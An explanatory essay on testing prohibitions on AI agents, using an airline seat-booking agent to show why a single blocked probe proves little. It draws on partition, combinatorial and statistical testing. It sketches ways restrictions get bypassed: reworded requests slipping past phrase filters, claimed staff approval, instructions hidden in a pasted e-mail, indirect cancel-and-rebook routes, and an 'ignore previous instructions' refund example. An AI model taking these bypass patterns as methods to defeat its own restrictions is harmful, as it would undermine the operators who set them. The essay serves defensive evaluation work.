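# Why one successful block says little about whether a prohibition holds

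## What one blocked attempt shows and what a prohibition claims

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model reads and writes text, and a tool is ordinary software, such as a database query or a payment function, that runs when the model writes a call to it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the model, the tools, and the instructions as an agent's three components. The instructions are standing text that describes the model's job and how to do it. Developers can also link several agents, so that one hands a conversation to another that has different tools.

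A prohibition is a rule that an agent must never do a certain thing or bring about a certain outcome, and a restriction is the mechanism meant to uphold it. A probe is one attempt to get the agent to break the rule, made to test whether the restriction works. A block is a probe that ends without the forbidden act, because the agent refused or a mechanism stopped it.

The OpenAI guide includes sample code for a guardrail, its term for an automatic check on what goes into or comes out of an agent. This one flags customers who may be about to leave. The code sends the agent "Hello!", which should pass, and then a remark about cancelling a subscription, which should trigger the check. OpenAI wrote the sample to show how the parts fit together and does not present it as a test plan, but a developer who copies it and runs no other tests has tried the check on only one message that it should catch.

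### Why "never" needs more evidence than "can"

"The agent can change a seat" and "the agent never changes a seat" are opposites, but they need very different amounts of evidence. Let F(r, p, t) stand for the statement that request r, handled by route p on occasion t, ends in the forbidden act. A route is the series of tools and agents through which the request passes. Then:

- "It can" means that F is true for at least one combination: ∃ r, p, t such that F(r, p, t).
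- "It never does" means that F is false for every combination: ∀ r, p, t, not F(r, p, t).

A single successful attempt proves the "can" claim and refutes the "never" claim, but a single block confirms "never" only for one combination of request and occasion. There are many other combinations, because requests differ in wording, language and the conversation that came before, and occasions include other runs of the same model and every run after somebody updates the model or adds a tool. A clean result, meaning a set of probes that were all blocked, is a longer list of single cases, so concluding "never" from it requires a further argument about the cases that nobody tried.

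Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970, dated August 1969) that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He used the same sentence in *Structured programming*, a working paper from the same month, and concluded there that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

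Dijkstra calculated that testing every possible multiplication on a computer at his university would take more than 10,000 years. Its circuit multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications, about 18 million billion, and each took some tens of microseconds. (His lecture *On the reliability of programs* uses a rate of 2¹⁴ multiplications a second and arrives at 30,000 years.) The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right. Dijkstra considered testing a sample insufficient too, because it could miss whole classes of critical cases. He proposed studying the circuit's internal structure, instead of treating it as a black box, until one could argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

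A prohibition on an agent has the same problem as the multiplier. Customers will send only a tiny share of all possible messages, but the developer does not know which ones.

Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can try every input if a function has a finite set of them, and that even when the inputs are infinite, a test shows the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. The first exception is useful for agents because the list of which agent may call which tool is finite and often short. A developer can check every entry in that list, but not every message that customers might write. The second exception is weaker for a language model than for a multiplier. A working multiplier returns the same product every time, whereas developers commonly run language models with some randomness in the choice of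 each next word. A model can therefore refuse a message on one run and comply with the same message on the next, so a block shows only that the prohibition held for that message on that run.

### An airline agent that must not change seats

OpenAI publishes a small airline customer-service workflow as example code for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A triage agent receives each customer and passes the conversation to one of two specialists. The FAQ agent answers questions about flights with a lookup tool, and the seat-booking agent changes seats with a tool named update_seat. Both specialists can hand the customer back to triage. The three agents and two tools make six agent-tool pairs. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) treats two of these pairs as allowed and four as forbidden, including the FAQ agent with update_seat.

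Suppose the airline adopts the prohibition "the FAQ agent must never change a seat booking". A tester writes to the FAQ agent, "Please change my seat to 14C." The agent replies that it cannot do that, and the tester records a block. The developer concludes that the prohibition holds. The agents and tools are OpenAI's. The tester, her messages and the airline's other arrangements are fictional throughout.

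The reply is compatible with several states of affairs in which the prohibition does not hold.

A filter may have blocked the attempt because of its wording. If the airline's software stops any message that contains "change my seat", the tester's message never reached the model. "Could you put me next to my daughter in row 14?" doesn't contain that phrase and would get through.

A blocked attempt may also mean only that the model happened to refuse on that run. Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested a copy of the workflow without the ban on the FAQ agent using update_seat, and the agent still called the tool only some of the time. A single run without a call can therefore happen whether or not the restriction is in place, and an agent that gives in to half of all such requests will pass a single-attempt test half the time.

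The attempt may have failed because the seat database was down. When a tool returns an error, an agent tends to apologise and report that it cannot help, which reads much like a refusal. The agent can change seats again once the database is back up.

The agent may also have done something else and never triggered the restriction. The software vendor Maxim AI has put online a copy of OpenAI's airline code in which the FAQ agent is told to identify the customer's last question, answer it with the lookup tool, and transfer the customer back to triage if it cannot answer. An agent that follows this routine may never attempt the forbidden call, so a guard on that call would have nothing to stop. For this reason, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) requires a positive trace that a test exercised a restriction, such as a logged rejection,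 a recorded refusal or an attempted call, and does not accept the mere absence of a tool call as evidence.

An example from the same paper shows how easily a few requests can miss something an agent is able to do. The researchers wanted an assistant to hand a conversation over to a Spanish-speaking colleague, which it was permitted to do. A program wrote requests to trigger the handover, revising each one after seeing the result of the last. The first three requests were plausible, but the assistant answered them itself, so a test that stopped there would have wrongly suggested that it never hands conversations over. The fourth request, which asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, produced the handover.

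Finally, the restriction may cover only the tool the tester had in mind. VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new Customer Service Agent framework* describes a larger airline demonstration from OpenAI that also has an agent for cancellations. If the airline let its FAQ agent cancel bookings as well, a customer who cancelled through it would lose the seat without any call to update_seat.

The number of routes matters because a prohibition holds only if every route is blocked. Dijkstra observed that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about pᴺ. The same calculation applies to routes if their restrictions fail independently. If each of ten restrictions has a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

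The tester in the example also relied on the agent's reply to judge what had happened. In testing, an oracle is whatever decides, after a test has run, whether the rule was broken. A reply is a poor oracle because an agent can write that it is unable to change a seat after a call has already gone through. Guardrail errors can mislead in a similar way. According to the OpenAI guide, guardrails run at the same time as the agent by default and raise an error if they detect a violation, so the error could arrive after the agent has begun to act. Comparing the booking record before and after the probe would show whether the seat changed, though not why.

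### Four kinds of restriction

How far a block generalises depends on what produced it. Restrictions on agents come in four main kinds.

An instruction is a sentence in the agent's standing text, such as "Never change a seat booking." The model processes it together with the customer's messages, and no software outside the model enforces it.

A trained refusal is a model's tendency to decline certain requests, which its maker instills through further training. The tendency carries over to every product built on the model. Makers mostly train refusals for requests that would be harmful anywhere, so an airline can hardly count on one to enforce a rule about seats.

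A filter is a separate check on messages or tool calls. It may be a list of forbidden phrases, a pattern match, or a second model that classifies each message as safe or unsafe. The OpenAI guide shows several filters working together on a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000.

A permission is a setting in ordinary software that determines which tools an agent can call and with what rights. In the code that Maxim AI reproduces, the FAQ agent has only the lookup tool. If the model writes a call to update_seat anyway, nothing runs.

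Instructions, trained refusals, lists of forbidden phrases and tool permissions can all lead to the same polite reply. Instructions and trained refusals work through the model, so their effect can vary with the wording and from run to run. A list of forbidden phrases has the same effect on the same message every time, but may have a different effect on a paraphrase. If the software enforces a permission correctly, it does not depend on wording or chance, but it covers only the tools that somebody thought to list. A tester who does not know which of these stopped her request cannot tell which other requests it would stop.

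A single block is even harder to interpret when a system has several layers of protection. The OpenAI guide warns that one guardrail is unlikely to give enough protection and recommends several, along with strict access controls. This is sensible, but it means that a block may come from the outermost layer alone. If a phrase filter catches the request about seat 14C, the test doesn't show whether the model would have refused it or whether the permission behind the model is set correctly.

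### Banning an act and banning an outcome

"The FAQ agent must never change a seat booking" can ban either an act or an outcome. If it bans an act, the FAQ agent must never call update_seat. A log of tool calls is enough to check that, and a permission can enforce it. If it bans an outcome, nothing the FAQ agent does may cause a passenger's seat to change. Checking that requires the booking record and a judgement about what caused each change.

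An FAQ agent that can cancel bookings could obey a ban on the act of changing a seat but violate a ban on the outcome, by cancelling a booking and rebooking the passenger in row 14. A strict ban on the outcome, however, would also forbid the airline's normal service, in which the FAQ agent returns a customer to triage, triage passes the customer to the seat-booking agent, and that agent changes the seat. The developer presumably wants something in between, such as "no seat changes through the FAQ agent unless the seat-booking agent makes the change", and has to write that down before anyone can test it.

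The choice also affects which probes are relevant. "Call update_seat for 14C" names the forbidden act. An indirect request, such as "Cancel my booking and book me again in row 14", asks for the forbidden outcome, or for steps that lead to it, without naming the act. A tester who has only the act in mind may not think to send one.

### Five ways to check a prohibition

There are five main ways to get from a few successful blocks to some confidence that a prohibition always holds. One is to sort requests and actions into equivalence classes, groups whose members a tester treats as alike, and test one example from each. Another is to test a large random sample, count the failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could still be. Property-based testing starts from a property, a statement that must hold for every input, and has a program search for a counterexample. In mutation testing,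 the developer breaks the system on purpose, for instance by deleting a restriction, and checks whether the tests detect the change. The last is to make the forbidden action impossible, so that less depends on how the model responds to any request.

The disagreement is about whether reworded and indirect requests get the same answer as the request somebody tried, whether blocking some actions prevents the outcome or only changes how it comes about, and whether an agent that passes its tests behaves the same way in use.

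## The case for testing one example from every class

Nobody can test every message that customers might send to the airline's FAQ agent. But if the agent treats all the messages in a group alike, testing one shows how it would handle the rest, and a short list of groups may cover every possible message. Testers call this method partition testing because it divides the possible inputs into equivalence classes that do not overlap. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe it as the natural way to test systematically while limiting the number of tests, although they doubt how much confidence a pass should give.

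Some restrictions are built to treat every member of a class the same way. If a tool permission depends only on the names of the agent and the tool, all messages that lead the FAQ agent to call update_seat belong to one class. Six tests, one for each agent-tool pair, show how the permission treats every message, provided somebody has read the code and confirmed that nothing else affects the result. Dijkstra wanted the same kind of argument for his multiplier.

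An instruction or a trained refusal works through the model, which has no code listing the classes. A theory of testing from the 1970s describes what a tester would need to know to rely on classes anyway.

### Tests that could prove there are no errors

Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, which Dijkstra had said testing could never do. Their theorem concerns the rule for choosing tests.

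Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, gives the theory in symbols. D is the set of all inputs, and OK(d) means that the program handles input d correctly. For the airline, D contains every request, and OK(d) means that request d does not end in a forbidden seat change. A test set T is any selection from D, and it passes if OK(t) is true for every t in T. A criterion C is a rule about which test sets are good enough, such as "at least one request in every language the airline serves". Goodenough and Gerhart defined two conditions on a criterion:

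- C is reliable if all test sets that satisfy it give the same result: for all T₁ and T₂ that satisfy C, T₁ passes if and only if T₂ passes.
- C is valid if any error would make some permitted test set fail: if there is a d for which OK(d) is false, then at least one T that satisfies C does not pass.

Suppose a filter stops "Please change my seat to 14C" but lets through "Could you put me next to my daughter in row 14?", and the agent then changes the seat. The criterion "send the message about 14C" is reliable because only one test set satisfies it, but it is not valid because that test set passes even though the prohibition does not hold. The criterion "send any one message" is valid because it allows the message about the daughter, which would reveal the failure, but it is not reliable because the result depends on which message the tester picks.

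The theorem is that if a criterion C is reliable and valid, and a program passes one test set T that satisfies C, then the program handles every input correctly. To prove this, suppose the program mishandles some input d. Because C is valid, the program fails some test set T′ that also satisfies C. Because C is reliable, T and T′ must give the same result, so the program fails T too. But it passed T, so there is no such d.

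Meeting one condition is easy, because for any given program every criterion is valid, reliable or both. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) credits this result to *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980). If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error but every permitted test set passes. The test sets then all agree, so the criterion is reliable. Meeting both conditions is much harder, because whenever the program has an error, every permitted test set has to catch one. Both conditions also depend on the program, so a criterion that meets them for today's FAQ agent may not meet them after somebody updates the model.

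Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no mechanical procedure can produce a reliable, finite test set for every program. He called a test set reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program has one, which combines Goodenough and Gerhart's two conditions. With such a procedure, anyone could decide mechanically whether any program is correct by running the tests, and computability theory rules that out. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no computable criterion can guarantee both conditions, and report that researchers then turned from ideal criteria to workable approximations.

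Howden's result is about all programs, so it doesn't rule out guarantees for particular kinds. Howden also identified classes of programs and errors for which testing the different paths through the code is enough. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* covers only control structures that can be modeled as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The permitted handovers among the airline's three agents might fit such a model, but the FAQ agent's response to an arbitrary message would not.

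### Classes that pass or fail together

Weyuker and Ostrand refined the 1975 theory with the idea of a revealing subdomain. Ernst's university lecture slides, *Testing*, define this as a class of inputs in which either every input triggers a particular error or none does, so a single test of the class is conclusive. If a tester's classes are all revealing for that error and together cover every possible input, one test from each is certain to find the error if it exists.

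The guarantee depends on knowing that the classes are revealing, which the tests cannot establish. According to Bougé, a tester who wants to draw a conclusion about infinitely many inputs from finitely many tests has to assume something about the untested inputs. This assumption, which he calls a uniformity hypothesis, is that if the program handles one member of a class correctly, it handles all of them correctly.

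Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, turns this into a way of judging any set of tests. He pairs the tests T with the hypotheses H that a tester needs to get from a pass to correctness, and requires that, given a working oracle:

H + success of T ⇔ correctness

The stronger a tester's hypotheses, the fewer tests are necessary. A tester who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests, while one who assumes nothing about how inputs group together has to try every input. Bernot complains that testers usually leave their hypotheses unstated. The airline developer who ran one probe and concluded that the prohibition holds was relying on the hypothesis that whatever stopped "Please change my seat to 14C" would stop every other request for a seat change, which is hard to believe once she writes it down.

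Hamlet and Taylor prove that if inputs are grouped by both the output a program gives and the output it should give, one successful test from every class means that the program is correct. For a prohibition, this grouping produces only two classes: requests after which the agent breaks the rule and requests after which it doesn't. The prohibition holds if the rule-breaking class is empty, but a tester could send many harmless requests without finding out whether it is. Hamlet and Taylor call such a partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing", because showing that a class is empty takes a proof.

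A defender of partition testing can accept all this. In practice, the classes are guesses about which requests the agent treats alike, and a tester who writes them down gives her colleagues specific claims to challenge. She also learns which kinds of request she has not tried.

### The airline prohibition as a grid

*The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes a way to derive tests from a system's specification. An engineer analyses the specification and writes formal test specifications, and a tool uses them to generate test descriptions. Constraints limit the number of tests.

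A similar analysis of the airline prohibition might start with what can vary from one request to the next. Suppose that the airline bans the FAQ agent from bringing about a seat change by any route, and that it has also given the agent tools for cancellations, upgrades and flight changes. The tester picks four factors:

- There are five ways of asking: a plain order, a hint, a request in Spanish, a claim that staff have already approved the change, and an instruction inside a pasted e-mail.
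- There are four routes to a changed seat: changing it directly, cancelling and rebooking, upgrading to another cabin, and moving to another flight.
- There are three user situations: a passenger who has not checked in, a passenger who has, and somebody asking about another person's booking.
- There are two points in the conversation: the first message, or a later one after several exchanges.

These make 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 cells. The developer tested only one of them: a plain order for a direct change, sent as the first message by a passenger who had not checked in.

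Running all 120 tests would be feasible here, but that number multiplies with every new factor. Combinatorial testing needs fewer tests because it covers combinations of only a few factors at a time. In the pairwise version, every value of every factor appears together with every value of every other factor in at least one test. The resulting list of tests is called a covering array. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an application that has to run on 72 platforms, each a combination of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. Ten tests are enough to cover every pair of these components.

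The airline grid has 71 pairs of values: 20 of way and route, 15 of way and situation, 10 of way and point, 12 of route and situation, 8 of route and point, and 6 of situation and point. It needs at least 20 tests, because each of the 20 combinations of way and route needs a test of its own. Twenty are also enough. In this array, each cell of the table is one test, and the entry gives the user's situation and the point in the conversation:

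| Way of asking | Direct change | Cancel and rebook | Upgrade | Other flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | not checked in, first | checked in, later | other's booking, first | not checked in, later |
| Hint | checked in, later | other's booking, first | not checked in, later | checked in, first |
| Spanish | other's booking, first | not checked in, later | checked in, first | other's booking, later |
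| Claimed approval | not checked in, later | checked in, first | other's booking, later | not checked in, first |
| Pasted e-mail | checked in, first | other's booking, later | not checked in, first | checked in, later |

In the array, the ways of asking are numbered from 0 to 4 and the routes from 0 to 3, and each cell gets the sum of its two numbers. The remainder after dividing that sum by 3 determines the situation, and the remainder after dividing it by 2 determines the point. Every row and every column contains all three situations and both points, and all six combinations of situation and point appear in the array.

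The developer's probe is the top left cell. Any test covers six pairs of values, one for each pair of factors, so her probe covered 6 of the 71. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2013) point out that any set of tests covers some share of the combinations, even if it wasn't designed to, and describe tools for measuring that share. A developer with a folder of old probes could use these tools to see which combinations are missing.

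The 20 tests cover every pair of values but only 80 of the grid's 154 combinations of three. If the agent breaks the prohibition only when somebody claims staff approval, asks it to cancel and rebook, and is asking about another person's booking, it can still pass all 20 tests. Sixty tests are enough to cover every combination of three.

### How many factors combine in a failure

Whether 20 tests are enough depends on how many factors usually have to coincide before something goes wrong. NIST's researchers began studying this in 1999 by collecting failures from different kinds of software and counting how many values had to occur together to trigger each one. Their guide reports the percentage of failures that involved no more than a given number of values:

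| System | One | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| Network security software | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance module | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 |

The browser and the server each had a few failures that took six values to trigger. In a separate set of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which attackers can use to make a system unavailable, one value was enough to trigger 93 per cent, and two were enough for 99 per cent.

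The collision-avoidance figures come from faults that researchers planted. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) describe the experiment in an article also titled *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. The module had 12 input parameters and 41 faulty versions. Pairwise tests detected 53 per cent of the faults, and tests of up to five-way combinations detected all of them. Covering all combinations of up to six parameters took 17,000 tests, which the researchers generated and ran in a few minutes.

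NIST concludes that pairwise testing is not sufficient for critical software, since it may miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more. But *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a NIST web page updated in 2024, describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", within reason and with no guarantee of finding every defect. NIST also reports that it has never seen a failure that needed more than six factors.

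Covering larger combinations takes more tests. According to Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, a system with 20 variables of five values each needs 444 tests to cover every three-way combination and 3,019 to cover every four-way combination. Adding variables increases the number much less. With 30 variables, four-way coverage takes 3,749 tests. An airline tester could therefore add factors such as the time of day or the type of ticket to her grid without greatly increasing the number of tests.

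Testing a prohibition also avoids what the NIST guide describes as the most glaring difficulty, working out the correct result for each test. The correct result in every cell of the airline grid is that the FAQ agent has not changed anybody's seat.

It is less clear whether the NIST percentages apply to language models, because the table includes none. The guide suggests that the pattern may arise because conditions in program code rarely involve many variables. Of 7,685 branching conditions in avionics software, 74 per cent contained a single variable and about 94 per cent contained one or two. Phrase filters and permission checks consist of conditions like these, so the pattern may well hold for them. A language model computes its reply from the whole conversation, without a short list of explicit conditions, so this explanation gives little reason to expect the same pattern in its refusals.

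The numbers also apply only to factors the tester included in the grid. If the agent gives in when customers write in verse, and verse is not among the five ways of asking, even running all 120 tests can miss that failure.

### What coverage measures

Pairwise testing is a coverage criterion. Coverage is the share of some listed set of cases that the tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that run at least once during testing. Branch coverage is the share of the directions the program can take at each decision that the tests follow, and path coverage is the share of complete routes from start to end. The list can also come from the specification, which makes coverage the share of requirements with at least one test. For an agent, it could be the share of its prohibitions that somebody has probed.

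If a criterion imposes 100 obligations and the tests meet 85 of them, coverage is 85 per cent. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two uses of this figure. It can be a stopping rule, so that testing ends once every item on the list has been tested, or a grade for the tests.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because an untested requirement or an unexecuted branch is a definite gap. *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (2007), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a method that is supposed to reduce several consecutive spaces to one. A single test input, "doesn'tEvenHaveSpaces", executes every statement in the method even though it contains no spaces. The chapter also warns that developers who must reach 80 per cent coverage under time pressure will almost certainly choose the simplest tests that get them there.

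Ernst gives two examples of full coverage that misses an error. One is a function that should return the smaller of two numbers, a and b:

1. Set the result to a.
2. If a is less than or equal to b, set the result to a.
3. Return the result.

Setting a to 1 and b to 2 executes every statement and gives the right answer, 1. Setting a to 2 and b to 1 gives 2, which is wrong. Branch coverage would have exposed this error, because it requires a test in which a is greater than b.

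Ernst's other example shows that a stricter criterion, testing every path through the code, can also miss a bug. A function should return the absolute value of a whole number, so that −3 becomes 3. The programmer meant to reverse the sign of every number below 0, but wrote −2 instead of 0. The code has two paths, one for numbers below −2 and one for everything else. Testing −3 and 3 follows both paths and gives the right answer both times, yet the function returns −2 and −1 unchanged. Rapps and Weyuker (1985) explain in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information* that if a program handles only some of the inputs on a path correctly, a tester who follows every path can still miss the error by picking those inputs.

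The airline grid can fail in the same way. "Change my seat to 14C" and "Switch me to 14C" are both plain orders for a direct change, but a filter for the phrase "change my seat" stops only the first. A tester who sends only the first fills the cell and reports full coverage, even though the second would still get past the filter. How much a tester can conclude from a filled cell depends on how often agents treat rewordings differently, which is an empirical question.

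Statement coverage is a particularly poor measure of how thoroughly a language model has been tested. The software that runs a model performs much the same operations for any message, so a test with a few harmless messages could execute nearly all of its code.

### Splitting classes on evidence

The usual remedy for a mixed class is to split it. In the absolute-value example, one test from each of three classes would have exposed the error: numbers up to −3, the pair −2 and −1, and numbers from 0 upwards. But the tester would need to know about the error to choose those classes. Hamlet and Taylor observe that after any missed failure, someone can describe a finer division that would have caught it, and they compare this to shooting an arrow first and painting the target around it.

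A tester can still find evidence about where to split classes before the next failure, for example in earlier failures. Ernst recommends saving every input that exposed a bug, checking that the test fails before anyone fixes the bug, and keeping the test afterwards. If a hint in Spanish once got the FAQ agent to rebook a passenger, hints in Spanish deserve their own class, and perhaps hints in other languages do too.

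The edges of classes are also worth testing, because the tester's boundary may differ slightly from the program's. Zhao, Lyu and Min found that ordinary partition tests are relatively ineffective at detecting small shifts in a boundary, and propose testing at the boundaries themselves. Ernst finds a boundary by treating two inputs as neighbours if one basic operation turns one into the other, then looking for neighbours in different classes. For the airline, a basic operation might be replacing one word. A tester could start with "Which seats in row 14 are free?", which the agent should answer, and change it one word at a time until it becomes a request to move.

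Checking which parts of the surrounding software the tests run can also show that the classes are wrong. If tests cover all the chosen combinations but leave many branches of the code unexecuted, NIST advises revising the classes or testing larger combinations. If the tests fill every cell of the airline grid but the code that rejects forbidden tool calls never runs, the grid probably lacks the requests that would lead the agent to attempt such a call.

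Testers can also use logs to define the classes. If a phrase filter stopped one message and the model refused another from the same cell, the tester has good reason to separate them, because the filter and the model are likely to differ on the next message. Sorting requests by the restriction that stopped them bases the classes on how the system works as well as on how the requests look to a person.

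Hamlet and Taylor's own analysis supports splitting of this kind. They found partition testing more valuable when the classes are narrow, when the classes target expected failures, and when failures are fairly likely. They also consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures so rare that nobody would otherwise see them until it was too late. A team can work backwards from such a failure, list the combinations of events that could cause it, and define a class for each. Many prohibitions on agents exist to prevent rare catastrophes of this kind.

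Hamlet and Taylor see no reason to think that passing the tests again, once developers have fixed the faults that a set of classes was designed to expose, is strong evidence about other kinds of faults. They argue that partition testing as people usually practise it adds little confidence, and that random tests do about as well.

The theory assumes that a program either always handles a given input correctly or never does. A language model's response to the same message can vary from run to run, so even a class containing only one message can be mixed, and splitting classes cannot fix this.

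## The case for random sampling and statistical bounds

Some testers stop looking for classes whose members always behave alike, and treat a broken prohibition as a chance event with an unknown probability p. They estimate p by random sampling, as a pollster estimates support for a candidate. The airline's tester would draw at random from a pool of requests, such as every message customers sent to the FAQ agent last month. This method still works when the agent's replies vary randomly, because p averages over runs as well as over messages.

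On this view, a tester can estimate how often the agent would break the rule across the whole pool of requests only if she samples the pool at random. If she picks 20 requests because they look revealing and all 20 are blocked, she can't calculate that rate, because her choices have no known relation to the pool. Hamlet and Taylor call random testing the only standard for reliability in use, although they regard it as a theoretical ideal and recommend it in practice only in special cases.

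### The upper bound after n blocks

Suppose the tester draws n requests independently, and each has probability p of ending in a forbidden seat change. The chance that all n end in a block is (1 − p)ⁿ. She then looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n random trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true failure rate, p, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) gives the general form, 1 − α^(1/n), for a confidence level of 1 − α.

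The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 1 − e^(−3/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Independent probes, all blocked | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | unusable |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

The developer who ran one probe and saw one block can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the agent gives in to more than 95 per cent of requests. She needs 299 blocks in a row to lower that bound to 1 per cent, and no number of blocks lowers it to zero. The 95 per cent confidence level means that testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it below the true rate at most one time in 20.

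Doctors use the rule of three for complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to fellow surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulators require the rule when a side effect did not appear in a drug's trials. The review adds that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because it gives an upper limit rather than an estimate.

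### What one block does to a belief

The upper bound leaves out whatever the tester knew beforehand. Bayes' rule puts it in. Suppose the developer thinks it as likely as not that her restriction leaks. A sound restriction would always block her probe, and a leaky one would block it 80 per cent of the time. After one block, the probability of a leak is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%

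The block has changed her estimate by only six percentage points. After ten independent blocks, 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 replaces 0.8 in the formula, and the probability falls to 0.107 / 1.107, or about 10 per cent. It takes 21 blocks to bring the probability below 1 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on how often a leaky restriction would stop the probe. If it would do so 99 per cent of the time, ten blocks only reduce a 50 per cent belief that the restriction is leaky to 47 per cent, and getting below 1 per cent takes 458 blocks. "Please change my seat to 14C" is probably such a probe, because almost any restriction on seat changes, even a bad one, would stop such a plain request.

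What one can conclude from a run with no failures also depends on what one believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent, 12 times the old agent's known risk. But a doctor might reasonably start by expecting about the same risk as before, and be 95 per cent sure that it is less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor would be 95 per cent sure that the risk is below 0.11 per cent.

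Statisticians use several starting beliefs meant to express ignorance, and these give different results, so using one doesn't remove the problem. For ten patients with no reactions, Winkler and colleagues found that the ceiling ranged from close to zero to 23.8 per cent, depending on the starting belief. A developer who was confident in her restriction from the start can therefore get a reassuring figure from a handful of blocks, even though the figure mostly reflects that confidence. She should publish her starting belief along with the result.

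Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a cautious upper bound in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If doctors had used the rule-of-three bound as the rate of false alarms, they would have overstated that rate and put her chance of having the disorder at about 2 per cent. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the rate gave a chance of about 5 per cent.

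### Ten repeats of one wording

All these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose the airline's restriction is a phrase filter that either blocks every wording or always misses the same fifth of them. The tester sends one wording, sees it blocked, and lowers her belief in a leak from 50 to 44 per cent. If she sends the same message nine more times, her belief should stay at 44 per cent, because even a leaky filter that blocked this wording once would block it every time. If she had instead sent ten random wordings and all were blocked, her belief would have fallen to 10 per cent.

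Repeating a message helps estimate how often the agent gives in to that message. If the agent's refusals vary from run to run, ten blocks in ten runs give an upper bound of 26 per cent on that rate, at 95 per cent confidence. The bound does not apply to other messages.

Most real test sets fall somewhere between ten repeats and ten unrelated requests, because their authors write many variations on a few templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey sampling to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If the prompts come in clusters of average size m, and results within a cluster have correlation ρ, the design effect is

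DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and n prompts carry about as much information as n / DEFF independent ones. Ten repeats that must all give the same result have m = 10 and ρ = 1, so the design effect is 10 and the effective sample size is one. Much weaker correlation also matters. With 25 prompts to a cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153. The correction is approximate, and Kaur advises against putting the reduced number straight into the formula for the exact bound. A statistical model that includes the clusters is better.

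Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's published description of the model, as an example of a muddled count. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, which is the figure that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

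### Random tests against one test per class

Sampling can miss faults because it may never draw from a small class of cases in which the agent always fails, so testers expected partition testing to do much better. Chen and colleagues recount that, in textbooks of the late 1970s, Thayer, Lipow and Nelson recommended random testing for a program's final check, while Myers called it "probably the poorest" method. In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared random and partition testing by simulation.

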